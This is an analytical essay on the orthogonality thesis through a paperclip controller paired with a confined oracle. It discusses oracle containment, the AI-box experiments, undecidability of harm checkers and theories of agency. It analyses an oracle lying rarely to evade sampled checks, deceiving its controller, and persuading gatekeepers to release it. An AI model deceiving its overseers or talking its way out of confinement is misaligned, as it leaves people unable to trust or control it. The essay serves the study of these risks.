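An oracle's keepers could try to catch it lying by asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and checking a random sample of its answers. They should choose the sample after the oracle has replied, because it might recognise test questions chosen in advance. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the keepers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest are false. This works well against an oracle that lies often, but if it lies only once in a million answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including the lie.

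Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". They recommended physical limits in every case but didn't think them sufficient. They still considered a safe oracle easier to build than a safe AI that acts freely. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each have to specify in detail the different values they wanted a freely acting AI to have, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This specification is easier to write because it doesn't depend on the controller's values, but for the same reason the oracle would be useful to almost any controller, including a paperclip maximiser.

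### The box experiments

Much of the belief that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement comes from a role-playing game that Yudkowsky devised. One player acts as an AI in a box and the other as its gatekeeper. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, they talk by text for two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the necessary words doesn't count, and the AI player may not use real bribes or threats.

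Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He won the first three games, although the gatekeepers stood to gain money by refusing, and lost the last two. The players agreed to keep their conversations secret. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that other people have replicated the result. It concludes that beyond some level of intelligence an untrusted AI shouldn't be allowed two-way conversations, and that at a higher level people should handle even its log files with great care.

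A single win refutes the claim that no words could persuade a determined gatekeeper. But Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers were typical people. They were volunteers in a game, and giving in would have released nothing dangerous. Without transcripts, nobody else can judge why some of them gave in. However, a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

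*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides better evidence about AI persuasion in general. It describes four preregistered experiments in which people talked with either an AI or a human persuader, assigned at random, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, which is a good reason not to treat human persuasiveness as an upper limit. But the participants weren't guarding anything, so the experiments are weak evidence about people who know that an AI wants to get out and have decided not to let it out.

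An appeal to pity wouldn't persuade the paperclip controller to release the oracle, though an offer of more paperclips might. The designers could prevent the oracle from arguing with the controller by letting the controller read only the oracle's probabilities and put them straight into its formula for choosing.

### No checker works for every program

The keepers might try to check in advance whether the oracle's program would do harm, instead of relying on a gatekeeper's willpower. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general procedure can do this. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

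The proof supposes that a perfect harm checker exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose the checker can take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
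4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and could harm people. They define containment as preventing the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Containment in this sense would require the checker, which is impossible.

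They compare the task with identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, researchers had not settled the behaviour of about 40 programs with only five internal states. An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024, although no general procedure can identify busy beavers either. So a problem can be undecidable in general even though people can solve every case they care about.

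### Safe designs and cautious refusals

The people confining a system don't need to judge every possible program, because they can choose which one to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They argue that designers should instead start with parts proved to have the right property and combine them in ways that preserve it.

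A standard neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. A network that runs in a loop until its own output signals a stop may never finish, but a limit on the number of loops guarantees that it will. A second program can then check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default, so that every output leaving the system passes the check, whatever the network computes.

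How much protection this gives depends on what the judge can check. A simple program can check that every answer is "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but to check that an answer about the mill won't lead to harm, the judge would have to predict what people will do after reading it. A controller with a judge that could do this might not need the oracle.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the class of programs and reject the idea. Engineers can prove things about the software that schedules trains, but a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world and be able to do any kind of computation. This is a strong objection to proving in advance how a superintelligence will behave, but a weaker one to limits that apply while the program runs. As Lampson pointed out, confinement is a constraint imposed on a running program, and it is meant to work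 on any program. If a program can send only one of three words, its keeper doesn't have to predict what else it might otherwise send.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the keeper must allow everything harmless. A keeper that refused everything would be safe without checking anything, and a useful one can refuse whatever it is unsure about. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states this precisely for a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. The gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Some operating systems already have such a gatekeeper, which admits extensions to the core of the system only if it can prove them safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof that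 the gatekeeper can check.

A cautious gatekeeper will reject infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. If the gatekeeper never approves a dangerous program, no such proof exists, so the program is harmless. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a similar choice for anyone verifying an advanced AI, between missing some genuine guarantees and issuing false certificates. Missing some is much better for a keeper, unless the only useful oracles are among the safe ones it rejects.

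Time limits help in theory. If programs may run for only a million steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running each one for that long in a sealed environment. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. The checker must also use nearly as much memory as the programs it judges, or more. This result applies only to checkers that must give a correct yes or no every time. A checker that is free to refuse can be far smaller than what it checks, so the result doesn't rule out using a small controller to guard a vast oracle.

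Difficult cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and found that only 1.6% ever did the forbidden thing. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but running them for 128 steps missed none of those whose behaviour he could establish. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident in them for all practical purposes. They rightly doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence, because an unwilling superintelligence could search for the cases that its keeper gets wrong.

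### How large a gap in ability

In Armstrong's argument, the people who build the box might do most of the work of confining the oracle, but a controller of human ability still has to read the answers. How much cleverer than the controller the oracle can safely be depends on which answers the controller accepts. The gap hardly matters if the controller accepts only formal proofs of theorems it has chosen, but even a fairly small gap might be too large if it converses freely with the oracle. Forecasts about the mill fall in between, because the oracle can't use a bare number to argue for its release but can give a false one.

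Outside limits therefore support the orthogonality thesis only up to some gap in ability, and nobody knows how large that gap is. Armstrong made a similar concession about his committee of overseers. Suppose convergence begins at one level of intelligence and containment fails at another. If containment fails at the higher level, there is a range in which every AI has the same few goals but people can still confine one and try to use its answers for a different goal, although confinement wouldn't make it honest. If containment fails first, there is no such range, because an AI below the level where convergence begins could have unusual goals anyway, and nobody could confine one above it. A believer in convergence can escape this version of the argument by claiming that any mind clever enough to converge is clever enough to get out. That may be true, but it is an extra claim that convergence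 does not imply.

Another objection is that even if one group contains its system, a rival could build a superintelligence with no box, or use its own oracle for something terrible. One participant in an online discussion of oracles said that researchers in the field already accept this, and work instead on what a group could achieve if it had the only oracle for six months. Another replied that the main papers on containment from 2010 to 2016 discuss only whether it is feasible, which leaves the impression that success would be enough. The objection is a serious problem for anyone relying on oracles for safety, but it doesn't weaken Armstrong's argument, which needs only one working oracle. The more groups have an oracle, the more likely it is that one of them will use it for a strange or terrible goal.

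## Whose goal the combined system has

If the oracle stays confined and gives the paperclip controller honest, useful answers, then according to the last step of Armstrong's argument, the two together are a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips. Someone could accept every earlier step and still see only a superintelligent oracle working for a less intelligent controller. Both descriptions fit the same physical events. They differ on whether anything is both superintelligent and has the goal of making paperclips, which believers in convergence say people could never build.

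### Three tests for having a goal

The pair easily passes Armstrong's informal test of reaching similar outcomes from very different starting positions. It ends up with a lot of paperclips whether it starts in a rich city, in a town with no steel mill or in the middle of a strike. The controller alone would also pass, but from a narrower range of starting positions, because an unexpected strike could bankrupt it. The pair's goal is the controller's goal, because the outcome would change from paperclips to vaccinations if a charity took over the oracle, but would stay the same if the oracle were replaced with an equally honest one that had different private wishes.

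But the test is too broad, because rivers would pass it by reaching the sea from many starting points, even though they have no goals. It also doesn't settle where the agent ends, since the pair plus the mill and its workers would pass too. Armstrong admits that it is "very tricky" to decide what counts as an agent with goals, and is willing to treat committees and corporations as agents if they act like agents. He also counts a system as intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively in general situations, whatever happens inside it. Definitions this broad make the last step of the argument almost automatically true, so a critic has to dispute the definitions.

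The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, the "intentional stance", depends on how an observer can best make sense of a system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the idea that an agent's behaviour can be usefully understood as trying to optimise an objective. Imagine a rival manufacturer who sees only what the pair buys. She would not expect an ordinary manager to avoid the mill months before the strike, or a benevolent superintelligence to make so many paperclips, so she predicts best by assuming that whoever runs the business is brilliant and wants paperclips. If the oracle began to lie about a plan to dig up a city, she would predict better by assuming two agents, one of which was misleading the other.

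Something can pass both tests by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it as well as something that was trying to. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they behave if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. The mouse is an agent because it would go left instead if someone started putting the cheese mostly on the left and it could learn this. An experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants as an end in itself. If its position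 no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

The same experiments would work on the pair. If the wire factory switched to making staples, the pair would stop leasing it. If money could no longer buy anything useful for making paperclips, the pair would stop responding to steel prices. By this test too, the pair wants paperclips and values money only as a means to making them.

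### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues also analyse a system that is much like a controller with an oracle. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If $R$ is the actual reward and $Q(A)$ is the critic's estimate for the chosen action $A$, their objectives are

$$U_{\text{actor}} = Q(A), \qquad U_{\text{critic}} = -(R-Q(A))^2$$

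In a detailed causal diagram of this system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents: the actor, whose goal is a high estimate, and the critic, whose goal is an accurate one. In a coarser diagram that leaves out the estimates, they find one agent, whose goal is reward. They consider both diagrams accurate, but they warn against a third that treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. An inspector who examined only an oracle whose goal is accuracy, and concluded that nothing was pursuing paperclips, would be making a similar mistake.

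The parallel isn't exact, because the critic rates the actions, while the oracle gives only probabilities and leaves the rating to the controller. But we can choose between diagrams here too. A diagram with only purchases and paperclips contains one very capable agent whose goal is paperclips, while one that also includes the questions and answers may contain two.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the diagram includes. If it included wire but not paperclips, the pair would appear to want wire for its own sake. So the test can't show which level of detail is right, though it can still show how much depends on the oracle's own motives.

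Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Most trained AI systems are similar, because they would behave differently only if someone retrained them. But a disinterested predictor's training is supposed to ignore the effects of its answers, so even the predictor and its training together wouldn't adapt if those effects changed. If the design works, the controller is the only agent, and the predictor is part of its equipment.

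The result is different if the oracle is benevolent and sometimes lies. Suppose the wire factory poisons a town, and the oracle has been understating the factory's output to keep the controller away. An experimenter makes the factory harmless without changing how many paperclips it can produce. The oracle now reports the true output, and the controller leases the factory. The pair's choice changed because of human welfare, with the same number of paperclips at stake. In the coarse diagram, the pair therefore cares about both paperclips and people, so it is not the superintelligence that Armstrong argued would result.

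### What groups of people suggest

People often talk about companies and governments as agents, even though their members want different things. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that we should take such talk literally. Part of their case is that a group sometimes has to accept a judgement that most of its members reject, or its judgements will be inconsistent.

Suppose a board of three directors will buy a mill only if it is both safe and profitable. The first director thinks it is both. The second thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. A majority thinks the mill is safe and a majority thinks it is profitable, but two of the three directors are against buying. If the board acts on its majority views on safety and profit, it will buy a mill that most of its members would not have bought.

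The controller and the oracle can also do something together that neither would have done alone. They lease the wire factory, whereas the controller by itself would have bought the steel mill and the benevolent oracle would not have bought anything for the sake of paperclips. But this is a weaker case than the board's. Once the controller has read and believed the forecast, it has all the reasons for the lease itself, so a well-informed controller is enough to explain the lease. The case is stronger if the controller follows a plan that only the oracle understands, since the oracle doesn't share the goal the plan serves. This is a problem for Armstrong, because the controller would have to ask a planning question, which a benevolent oracle has more reason to refuse.

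Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individual members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The pair is certainly flexible, and the controller can speak for it when it signs contracts. Acquiescence is harder to establish. Someone can go along with a purpose without sharing it, as many employees do, so an oracle that cares only about human welfare might still be a member of the group if it answers willingly. One that answers because its keepers have left it no alternative seems more like a prisoner. Commitment is also doubtful, because the controller can't promise that the oracle will keep giving good advice, even though it can promise that the pair will pay its suppliers.

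Members may also misreport their views to get the result they want. The third director could block the purchase by pretending to think the mill unprofitable. An observer can then no longer predict the board just by treating it as one agent, and has to know what each director wants. The same is true of a pair whose oracle lies.

### Refusal, merger and conversion

If the oracle could refuse to answer, the pair would make paperclips only up to the point where the oracle objected. By Armstrong's test, the pair's goal would be something like "paperclips, within limits that the oracle will accept". Armstrong considers a more formal version for human-level AIs, in which two agents within a single program negotiate a joint goal. He expects little or no loss of efficiency, since committees of two can work very well. A superintelligent agent with a compromise goal would count against convergence if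 the compromise were outside the small set of permitted goals. Running a modest paperclip business that harms nobody might well be outside that set, but a moral superintelligence could also agree to run one as a means to something better.

Putting the controller and oracle into one program would make it more natural to call them one mind, but it needn't change how either part works, so the three tests would give the same results. People do think of modules differently from captives, but mainly because modules usually have no aims of their own. The part of the brain that recognises faces doesn't love anyone, and nobody takes this as evidence that the person doesn't. An oracle that wanted to stop the paperclips being made would therefore still be a captive inside the same program, whereas an oracle without aims could be a module even if it were in another building.

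Bostrom suggests that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. When a paperclip agent consults an oracle, the desire for paperclips guides the agent's purchases and questions, but it needn't guide how the oracle thinks. Bostrom also suggests that if software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, a benevolent oracle isn't part of the paperclip agent, however closely the two are connected. A predictor with no final values could be part of any agent that used it.

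The oracle might also gradually adopt the controller's goal, as Armstrong expects a humanlike employee or hostage to do. Kenton and colleagues' method merges agents that have the same objective, so it would then count the oracle and the controller as one agent. The researchers regard such merging as an error, because the method also merges a person with a robot that is helping her. The error would hardly matter here, because the oracle alone would be a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips.

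But this case can't refute convergence without assuming that convergence is false, because a believer in convergence will deny that a moral superintelligence could come to want paperclips. The oracle would also have a reason to resist the change, since people would probably be worse off if it stopped caring about them.

### A wise captive and a modest master

A moral realist can turn the two-agent description into an objection. Suppose that any mind that understands what is good is motivated to pursue it. The oracle understands what is good and therefore cares about people. The controller wants paperclips, but it is no more intelligent than an average adult, and the realist can accept that such a mind might have a strange goal. The two agents together still don't form a single mind that is both superintelligent and devoted to paperclips.

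This objection succeeds if convergence is a claim about single minds and the oracle is a mind with its own values. The coarse diagram doesn't refute it, because the realist can accept the diagram as a description of behaviour and still hold that understanding and caring happen in the parts.

The objection does need strong assumptions about morality. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) lists three: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". According to survey figures in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards moral realism, and about 41% accept or lean towards internalism, the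 view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

One reply is that risk depends on behaviour, which is partly why Bostrom uses a thin definition of intelligence. If the pair turned a city into wire, the harm to the residents would be the same even though the mind that understood this was wrong was not the mind that wanted the wire. The realist could keep the claim about single minds, but that claim would no longer give people a reason to feel safe.

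This reply works only if the pair behaves as a single paperclip maximiser would. A realist who thinks the oracle cares about people will expect it to lie or refuse to answer before the city is destroyed. The dispute about minds then depends on whether anyone can get honest answers from an unwilling oracle.

### If beliefs can motivate

The realist's premise about the oracle is also open to doubt. Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs are motivating by themselves, and all three could apply to an oracle.

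One possibility is that the oracle wants above all to be accurate. It could then believe that helping the controller was wrong and feel some pull to stop, but still answer truthfully. Such an oracle would by itself be a superintelligent mind with a goal that convergence probably rules out.

Alternatively, the oracle might never form the motivating beliefs. It could know everything about steel, strikes and wages but be unable to see that destroying a city is wrong. This is harder to accept for an oracle that is supposed to be better than humans at almost everything, unless moral understanding requires some special faculty.

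Bostrom's remaining possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. The disinterested predictor comes fairly close, because it could assign a high probability to "turning people into wire is wrong" without having any motivation that this probability could affect. Bostrom adds that it would have to be possible to build such a system to pursue any given goal. In the combined system, the controller would supply the goal.

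Dung replies to the realist differently, granting even a strong form of internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and have no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

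If Dung is right, an oracle could answer every question in ethics correctly and still not object to answering the controller's questions about wire. The realist could say that such an oracle lacked real moral understanding, but its forecasts would be just as good.

Dung accepts that the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if a system needed particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something similar, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Perhaps, then, a system can't learn to forecast a strike without coming to care about the strikers. That would make it hard to build a single superintelligence that wanted only paperclips, but the controller could still use what the caring oracle had learned if the oracle answered honestly. On this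 point, the combined system is a stronger argument for the thesis than a lone paperclip maximiser.

### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses two notions of intelligence. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control requires general intelligence, of the kind humans have. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal.

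Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back and realise, for example, that someone might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would never step back further and consider whether winning at chess was so important. They think it is arbitrary to assume that the system could consider killing everyone to win but could not consider that some things matter more than winning.

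The combined system has a reason for the line, because the oracle can think about whether paperclips are worth having but the controller asks it about steel. The pair can therefore have general intelligence without applying it to its goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that this is only a very capable instrument in bad hands, not a general superintelligence. They already accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Like the realist, they could deny that the pair is one superintelligent mind without denying that it is dangerous.

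Their argument also raises a problem for the controller, whose goal Armstrong treats as fixed. They point out that a human raised to count grains of sand could think about this goal and revise it. A controller as capable as an average adult might do the same. It might also ask the oracle what is worth wanting, and find the answer persuasive. If moral judgements always motivate, a convinced controller would have some motivation to give up paperclips. A designer who wanted to prevent this could let the controller read only forecasts, or build one that is less reflective than a human.

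Häggström explains why a paperclip maximiser might reflect on its goal and keep it. It can judge another goal only by how many paperclips would result. Switching to protecting ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a stable goal, which the Tall Order would rule out. The circularity matters less for the controller, since the Tall Order concerns only sufficiently intelligent agents.

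An exception that could matter for the pair arises when changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read a paperclip maximiser's code and offers it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. The maximiser accepts, because that gets it the most paperclips. A confined oracle has no paperclips to give, but it could offer the controller a design for a far better factory on condition that the controller first adopted a kinder goal. If the controller believed the offer and could prove that it had changed, it might accept to get more paperclips.

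### Goals that a system has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggests another way a paperclip maximiser could become moral. Almost any interesting goal is too complicated to program in full, so the system would have to work out the details itself. "Maximise paperclips", for example, doesn't settle whether to count a clip too small to hold paper, or one that will never be used because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. But correcting a final goal seems to require a further standard, and that standard would then be the real final goal. Petersen thinks overall coherence can serve as the standard, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

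A system reasoning this way would look for a version of its goal that fits with the rest of its beliefs and plans, including those of its future selves. For software that can copy itself, Petersen sees no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between an earlier self and the people who designed it. The system would therefore take its designers' purposes into account, and then other people's, since no sharp line separates the designers from other people either. Petersen thinks making everyone's goals coherent with one another may simply be ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be moral at about 30%.

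Each step is plausible, but the last ones are the weakest. A system can recognise that its designers wanted useful paperclips without giving their wishes any weight. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible.

Much about the combined system depends on who fills in the details of its goal. If the controller asks the oracle for a plan and lets it decide what counts as a paperclip, the oracle might reasonably conclude that paperclips are for holding paper and leave some people alive to use them. If the controller does its own scoring, it needs only an average adult's idea of a paperclip. Petersen allows that his argument would not apply to a superintelligence with a goal simple enough to specify in advance. A controller could also use a goal of this kind, such as the number of objects of a certain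 alloy, shape and size.

Petersen's doubts about the boundaries between agents affect both sides of the dispute about the pair. The realist's objection that no single mind both understands and wants paperclips requires a clear line between the two minds. If there is often no fact about where one agent ends and another begins, it may not be a fact that the two minds are separate, or that they form the single agent Armstrong claims they do.

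Petersen treats conflict within a system as a sign that it contains two agents. His example is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Someone who plots against herself like this looks more like two agents in conflict than one person with odd tastes. An oracle that invents strikes to keep the controller away from steel mills is in the same kind of conflict with it. An oracle that simply answers has no such conflict with the controller, so there is much less reason to count them as two agents.

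## Possible in principle, possible to build, and equally efficient

If the controller and the oracle do form one superintelligent agent that wants paperclips, how much this proves depends on which version of the orthogonality thesis is meant, because people use the name for claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a superintelligence that wants paperclips is logically possible, meaning that a description of one contains no contradiction. This could be true even if the agent needed more computing power than the universe can supply. A stronger claim is that such an agent could exist in our universe, perhaps after aliens had worked on it for a million years. A still stronger claim is that people could build one. The strongest claim is that it would also be as efficient as a superintelligence with any other goal, so wanting paperclips would never put it at a disadvantage.

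A captive oracle attached to a paperclip controller is a contrived design. Someone could accept that it works and still think that no mind would come to want paperclips naturally as it grew more intelligent.

### What defenders of the thesis claim

Bostrom's version is about logical possibility. In a footnote, he denies that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence. He also expects that an AI that only counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with anything like human values.

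Armstrong separates what could exist in theory from what people could build. In theory, a mathematical ideal called AIXI would be better than any other agent at collecting whatever rewards its designers chose, but no computer can run it. To extend the argument to our universe, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with goal G that has to design an AI for ordinary hardware. If the being would succeed, an efficient AI with goal G can exist, even though the being itself can't. Anyone who denies that such an AI can exist must say that the being would fail, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail too.

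The thought experiment isn't independent evidence, because if no such AI were possible, even a perfect designer would fail to build one. Armstrong acknowledges that these consequences only illustrate how strong the original denial is. He is more cautious about agents that people could build. He doesn't think his arguments "prove" the thesis for them, though they make it more likely, and he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

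Yudkowsky's article on Arbital divides the thesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, the possible agent designs include one that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because its only difficulty is finding actions that produce paperclips. The thesis doesn't cover goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

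The strong form could turn out to be false. If agents that wanted paperclips had special trouble keeping that goal, or designing successors that shared it, Yudkowsky would count this against the thesis. The thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal, so it could still be true even though some designs can't hold some goals. For example, a computable relative of AIXI can care only about what reaches its senses, so it would be hard to make it care about diamonds out in the world.

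Arbital also states two narrower claims about what people could build. "Value loadability" means that at least one feasible way of building advanced agents leaves the builders free to choose the goal. "Pragmatic inevitability" means that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that behaves as if it were pursuing one particular goal. Both could be true, since "almost all" allows exceptions. If the combined system works, it is the kind of method that value loadability requires, because replacing the controller replaces the goal. It would refute convergence, but it wouldn't show that the usual methods of building a superintelligence leave its goal open.

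### If people can build an oracle

Armstrong's oracle argument supports the claim about what people could build only if they can build an oracle, and it gives no reason to think they can. Armstrong's thesis about superhuman AIs is also conditional, but on people being able to build superintelligent AIs at all. Someone could accept that people will build a superintelligence but deny that they could build an oracle first.

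Wei Dai objected under Armstrong's 2012 forum post that the only practical routes to superintelligence might severely restrict its goals. Dai's examples were evolutionary methods, and copying the smartest humans into computers and letting them modify themselves. Dai suggested that attempts to build general-purpose AIs, oracles and planning tools might "get nowhere", meaning they would fail to compete with humans, until someone already had a superintelligence.

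In that case, the first superintelligence would exist before any oracle, and anyone who wanted an oracle would probably need its help. A benevolent superintelligence could build one, but wouldn't build one for a paperclip maximiser. Every step of Armstrong's argument could therefore be sound without people ever being able to use it.

But Dai's routes would not produce convergence by themselves. Copies of the smartest humans would start with widely varying goals, so something in self-modification would have to narrow the range. Otherwise, Dai's scenario supports incompleteness.

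The prediction that general-purpose answerers would make no progress looks weaker now than it did in 2012. AI systems that answer questions on almost any subject already compete with human experts, and people built them without needing a superintelligence. Dai could still be right about the step from these systems to superintelligence, if it requires methods that also determine the system's goals.

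The current way of building AI may restrict goals more mildly. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum essay about AI design, suggested that large models trained on broad data are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that data, which roughly means any goal a human might have. Making paperclips is probably such a goal by now, because people have written so much about machines that pursue it.

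Dai also asked whom the defenders were arguing against, if they meant only theoretical possibility. Dai doubted that any AI researcher thought arbitrary goals would be impossible even for a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power. One answer comes from a comment on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, which says it was once surprisingly popular to think that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would be smart enough to work out what is right. The weak thesis is enough to refute that view, since a single possible exception disproves a claim of necessity. But it is not enough to show that AI is dangerous. TheAncientGeek, replying to Dai, pointed out that the case for danger has several steps, each of which needs a probability that isn't negligible.

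### Slightly less efficient than a rival

Yudkowsky gave the thesis a 99% probability on Arbital, where readers could record their estimates. In a comment on the article, Christiano (2015) called that figure "clearly crazy" if the thesis is about efficiency. A very stupid search can pursue any goal if it has unlimited computing power, but we can infer little from that about agents with limited resources.

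Yudkowsky asked whether he and Christiano meant the same thing by the thesis. He would count it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, for example, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, which required the agent's relative efficiency to approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated. Even for an agent that was only 50% as efficient, Christiano thought 99% confidence was far too high, but he was willing to say "very likely".

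Christiano suggested several ways in which serving a goal could take extra resources. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent. Suppressing them would take constant effort, and an agent that let its character drift with competition could save some of that effort. Some useful algorithms may also work by optimising what a system senses, and redirecting them to something in the outside world might take a fixed share of the system's resources.

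The remaining suggestion is that a complicated goal might take at least slightly more resources to pursue than a simple one, because of where it is stored. If the goal takes up only a billionth of an agent's memory, the agent's smaller processes can't each contain a copy. They would have to be useful for the goal without representing it, and perhaps general-purpose processes can't be directed to an arbitrary goal that way. The agent could store a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer might take more space than the simplest goals do.

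Christiano offered these only as possibilities. He doubted the thesis mainly because nobody understands the subject well, and he thought the only robust argument for it was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal. Arbital's article illustrates the gap between what is possible with unlimited computing power and what is efficient. As of early 2017, the most recent designs for agents that reliably keep their goals while reasoning about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that meant exactly $2^{2^n}$ steps, a statement of size 10 would take about $10^{308}$ steps. Yudkowsky replies that someone who denies the thesis must believe that researchers can make such designs efficient for some goals and not for others. That would be strange, but Christiano was suggesting ways it could happen.

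None of this supports the hope that superintelligences will be moral. Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to turn out to be an inefficient goal, and that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

Yudkowsky asked how much a 5% handicap would matter to an AI with human values. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. If one project is $e$ times as efficient as the other, its chance of winning is

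$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Christiano gave only the result for a 5% handicap, but the same formula covers larger ones.

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |

A 5% handicap hardly matters here because luck has a much larger effect. If the projects were more closely matched, with productivity typically varying by only 10%, the handicap would cut the chance of winning to about 35%. It also matters proportionally more when there are more competitors. With ten otherwise equal projects, it would lower one project's chance from 10% to about 8.9%. Taking other considerations into account, Christiano guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, and called it "regrettable but far from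 catastrophic".

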